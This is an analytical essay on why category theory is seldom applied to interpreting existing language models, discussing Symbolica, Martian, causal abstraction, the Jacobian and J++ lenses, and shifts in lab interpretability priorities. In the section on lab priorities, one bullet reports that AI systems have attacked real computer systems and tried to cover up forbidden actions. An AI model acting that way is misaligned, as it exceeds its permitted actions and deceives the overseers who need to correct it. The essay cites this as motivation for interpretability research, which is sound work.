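Few people have tried to use category theory to interpret an existing language model. Its advocates have raised tens of millions of dollars and given tutorials at major AI conferences, but most of that effort has gone into designing new systems. Researchers have applied circuit and feature analysis, despite its problems, to models with trillions of parameters, but they have not applied category theory at that scale.

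### Little use, some interest

The survey by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, so its table of contents gives a rough idea of what the field considered important in January 2025. It has headings for sparse dictionary learning, probes, benchmarks and circuit discovery, but none for category theory. This is weak evidence that the field considered category theory unimportant, because a survey can discuss a subject without giving it a heading, and most of the categorical frameworks for interpretability came out after the survey. Sharkey and colleagues did see room for theory, since one heading is "Current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations".

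The later frameworks have seen little use so far, and none relies on results from a trained network. Most of this work is too recent for citation counts to mean much.

Category theory gets some attention at conferences. Mahadevan's *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (2026) was a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It followed a 2025 tutorial at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and that earlier tutorial led to Mahadevan's paper *Rethinking AI* (2026). But all of this work is part of one researcher's programme, which is mainly about building systems.

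For example, the 2026 tutorial covers diagrammatic backpropagation, which trains a model to make diagrams commute. If f followed by g should equal h, training adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between the two results. In the clock example with fitting errors, "add 3, then add 4" and "add 7" ended about 0.105 apart, so the penalty would be about 0.011. Mahadevan reports that in a student's course project, the method gave an eightfold speedup over an ordinary transformer on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. But someone interpreting an existing model wants to know whether its diagrams already commute.

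Interpretability also competes with other applications for category theorists' time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026), John Baez called for new mathematics to describe the biosphere and the climate, and more than 100 mathematicians have since joined him in modelling real-world systems.

### Symbolica and Martian

Symbolica, a company that wants to build new kinds of AI models, turned to category theory only after its first plan proved unviable. Gavranović and Paul Lessard, who were then its research leads, gave this history in a comment on *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), and the same statement appears in the forum thread *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*. The company began about two years before the comment with $2 million and a plan to use hypergraph rewriting, which computes by repeatedly replacing parts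 of a web of relations. It switched to categorical deep learning about five months before the comment, and then raised $31 million. Progress on a separate text model also helped persuade the investors.

Symbolica still describes a categorical architecture, different from a language model, that should write provably correct programs, but says in *Neural + Symbolic* that it has not solved this problem and that success is not guaranteed. Its posts from December 2025 to March 2026 are about Agentica, a framework for AI agents that runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Agentica lets a model interact with running programs through code, which does not require category theory. In March 2026, Symbolica reported that Agentica scored 36% on the public tasks of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.6 by itself scored 0.2%. NVIDIA has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own agent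 system. Gavranović and Lessard have both left Symbolica.

Symbolica's history is not much of a test of category theory as an interpretability tool. The company has not shown that its categorical architecture works, and even a success would have produced a new kind of model rather than a way to interpret existing ones.

Martian has been more interested in existing models. SiliconANGLE (2023) described its "model mapping" as a way to convert a language model into a form easier to study, such as a readable program. Martian's *Model Mapping* uses functors for the conversion, so converting two pieces of a network separately and joining the programs should give the same program as converting both pieces together. Programmers could then check the program with their usual tools.

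The functor equation alone is a weak requirement here, as it was for the clock. Converting every piece of every network into a program that does nothing also satisfies it. Most of the work is making each program behave like the piece it came from, and the equation doesn't provide a method for that. Martian also gives sparse autoencoders as an example of its categorical approach, but the objective used to train them contains no categorical equation.

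In December 2025, Martian, a company that has promoted functors for years, announced a $1 million prize for interpretability research focused on models that write code. Its call lists category theory as one of several foundations it is exploring, along with kernel methods, differential geometry and random matrix theory. Entrants do not have to use any of them. Martian also asks for comparisons with simple alternatives such as linear probes and prompting, and for mathematical definitions that connect to concrete methods or benchmarks.

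### What would the categories be?

There seems to be no survey of why language-model researchers don't use category theory, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most direct evidence comes from a forum for category theorists. In *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ardalan (2025) asked whether anyone had considered a categorical reading of Geiger and colleagues' paper on causal abstraction, and added that it was not clear what the categories would be. Others suggested two papers on causal abstraction, and one participant called it a moral imperative to figure out mechanistic interpretability, but nobody directly answered the question about the categories.

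Englberger and Dhami build the categories from the variables and mechanisms of a causal model. But researchers still have to decide which groups of neurons count as variables. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten neurons from the same layer into groups, and about 52 trillion ways to sort twenty. Each grouping gives a valid diagram, so the definition does not help researchers choose between them.

Circuit analysts have a procedure for finding a model's parts. An attribution method ranks components by their effect on the output, and the analyst tries to label and group the highest-ranked ones. The result may be wrong, but anyone can run the procedure on a new model and get something to test. Gauderis and colleagues frame interpretability as an optimisation problem, which could eventually provide a category-theoretic procedure. Until someone builds the optimiser, a category theorist who wants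 to study a language model has to take the parts from circuit analysis, so circuit analysts seem to have little reason to use category theory.

### Benchmarks, averages and effort

Several other explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from what people have published and not reasons that researchers have given.

One reason language-model researchers seldom use category theory is that it has not yet produced a method that outperforms others on a benchmark. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Without such results, category theory is hard to recommend to someone trying to explain a model.

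For comparison, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that language-model researchers can use immediately. It improves on the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that describes how small changes in activations affect later ones. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, so noisy derivatives at some positions can distort the result. For example, if four positions give 2, 2, 2 and −6, the average is 0, although three of them agree.

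The new version, called the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly remove the bad clusters from the average, which in the example would bring it back to 2. The new lens is still one linear map per layer, so researchers can swap it in for the old one. It also found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Kola Ayonrinde, who led the project, is apparently the same person who wrote the categorical framework with Gauderis and colleagues, but the lens does not use category theory.

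Category theory's lack of a procedure that researchers can run seems to be a bigger obstacle than its lack of a benchmark win. Sparse autoencoders became popular even though simple baselines often beat them, and they came with both a procedure to run and features to look at.

Another possible obstacle is that the basic equations of category theory are exact, while most findings about trained networks are approximate. The Jacobian lens illustrates this too. On a single input, Jacobians compose, because by the chain rule the derivative across two blocks of layers is the product of the derivatives across each block. Jacobians averaged over several inputs generally don't compose. Suppose the first block multiplies small changes by 1 on one input and by 3 on another, and the second block multiplies them by 3 and by 1. Together the blocks multiply small changes by 3 on both inputs, so their combined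 average is 3, but each block's average is 2, and the product of those averages is 4.

The averaged maps therefore do not form a functor, but they can still work well for reading concepts. This may not be a permanent obstacle, because researchers can measure how far the maps are from composing, and some work on enriched categories already tracks such errors. The calculation suggests an experiment that users of the lens might not otherwise think of, but those who only want readable concepts have little reason to run it. A commenter in *Any thoughts on Symbolica?* raised a related but broader worry that structured approaches have a poor record on tasks with messy boundaries.

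Researchers who want commuting squares can already get them from causal abstraction, without learning about functors. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the main paper on causal abstraction, also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the idea was well known in the field before the newer categorical versions appeared.

Category theory is probably also seldom used because it takes a long time to learn. In 2024, Symbolica's research leads were looking for experts in either category theory or deep learning who had a strong interest in the other, which suggests that few candidates knew both. But interpretability researchers do learn difficult mathematics when they expect it to help. The teams that studied networks trained on multiplication tables used the representation theory of finite groups, which also takes a long time to learn.

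The aims of the people who already know category theory seem to matter more. They are best placed to find a use for it in existing language models, but few are looking for one. Symbolica and Mahadevan instead want to build systems with better structure, as do Gavranović and colleagues in their work on architectures. If they succeed, their models may need less interpretation.

### Near-term work at the laboratories

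Large AI companies have recently moved away from long interpretability research programmes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could try to solve directly.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons:

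- Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only a model's text may miss more.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why.

Neither announcement is about category theory, but a diagram of components and their interactions would have served the old aim better than it serves the new ones. An investigator who wants to know why a model hid a particular action needs an explanation of that episode, and may not care whether an equation holds for every input. However, Lindsey also wants to describe model cognition at different levels of abstraction, and refinement and causal abstraction are methods for relating such levels.

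The change in priorities may keep category theory rare in the field, but it can't explain why it was rare before. Anthropic's team spent years on the long-term programme and chose features and circuits for it. The change also makes detailed circuit analysis a lower priority.

Martian's founders offered a different explanation in an interview with Cerebral Valley, arguing that the largest AI companies have little incentive to fund interpretability because they sell capabilities. Martian sells a router that sends each request to the most suitable model, so it profits from understanding models better. The founders' argument might explain a lack of interpretability research in general, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done such research, and the argument does not explain why they chose methods other than category theory.

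### Could the mathematics come first?

Defenders of category theory can reply that mathematics often takes a long time to become useful. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a forum post from February 2023 or earlier, uses algebraic topology as an example. Students start with laborious details, such as a definition of a triangle's boundary that accounts for the order of its corners, and end up with tools that work on shapes they have never seen before. Early theory about neural networks might likewise look unrelated to the questions people care about.

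The post acknowledges that the work will probably take experienced researchers many years and that it is a strategy for a world where advanced AI arrives slowly. It also expresses doubt that the comparison with physics holds, because a trained network may be harder to describe mathematically than nature is.

Category theory came out of algebraic topology. Topologists had been calculating with particular shapes for decades before Eilenberg and Mac Lane developed it, so the general theory had many results to organise. Interpretability has far fewer fully understood circuits to organise, so a general theory may be premature. A commenter on the post also doubted that new mathematics was needed, noting that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* uses only existing tensor algebra.

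Martian's call for entries cites causality, which gave researchers a language for interventions, and superposition, which gave them a way to think about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Both ideas led to many experiments because the next step was obvious. For causality it was to swap activations between runs, and for superposition it was to train a sparse dictionary. The categorical frameworks have been slower to suggest a next step. Martian also doubts that undoing superposition is the main obstacle to understanding modern models, so an idea can produce many experiments and still misdirect a field.

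The defenders have a stronger case when they point out that circuit research lacks agreed definitions. Martian lists some basic questions without clear answers, and category theory helps with them to different degrees:

- **When are two explanations the same at a suitable level of abstraction?** Refinement and natural transformations both give exact answers.
- **What makes an explanation correct, as opposed to merely correlated with behaviour?** A commuting square is part of the answer, but a flexible enough map can make the square commute for almost any algorithm.
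- **Should the parts be neurons, features, circuits or modules?** Category theory can describe all of them and doesn't favour any.

Circuit researchers have also made progress without agreeing on definitions. Replacing "Texas" with "California" makes the model answer "Sacramento" however one defines a feature. Definitions matter more when two teams disagree about the same network, as they did over the multiplication tables. Wu and colleagues made progress on that dispute without category theory, by turning the rival explanations into proofs about accuracy.

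### A record that could change minds

So few people have tried applying category theory to language models that there are hardly any failed attempts. Its rare use is therefore, by itself, weak evidence against it.

Defenders of category theory would have a good case if someone built a procedure that takes an unfamiliar language model and returns a diagram whose equations correctly predict the results of new interventions. The predictions would have to be better than those from an attribution graph made with the same resources, and an independent team would have to replicate the result. For example, the procedure might predict that a model answering two-step questions uses the same second step for cities and landmarks but a different one for birthplaces. One such prediction, published before the experiment and then confirmed, would be more persuasive than another framework that unifies existing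 methods.

If the mathematics really takes decades, expecting this within a year or two would be unfair. But without any deadline, nobody could tell whether the programme had failed, so its supporters should name some intermediate results. A reasonable first one would be to measure the composition error in a language model and show that it is smaller than in an untrained copy.

The sceptics would have a good case if several well-funded teams seriously tried category theory and their diagrams only restated what circuit analysts had already found. Their case would also be stronger if people who know both fields repeatedly chose other methods when they needed a working tool. The J++ lens may be one example of this, but one project is weak evidence because researchers often use different tools for different jobs.
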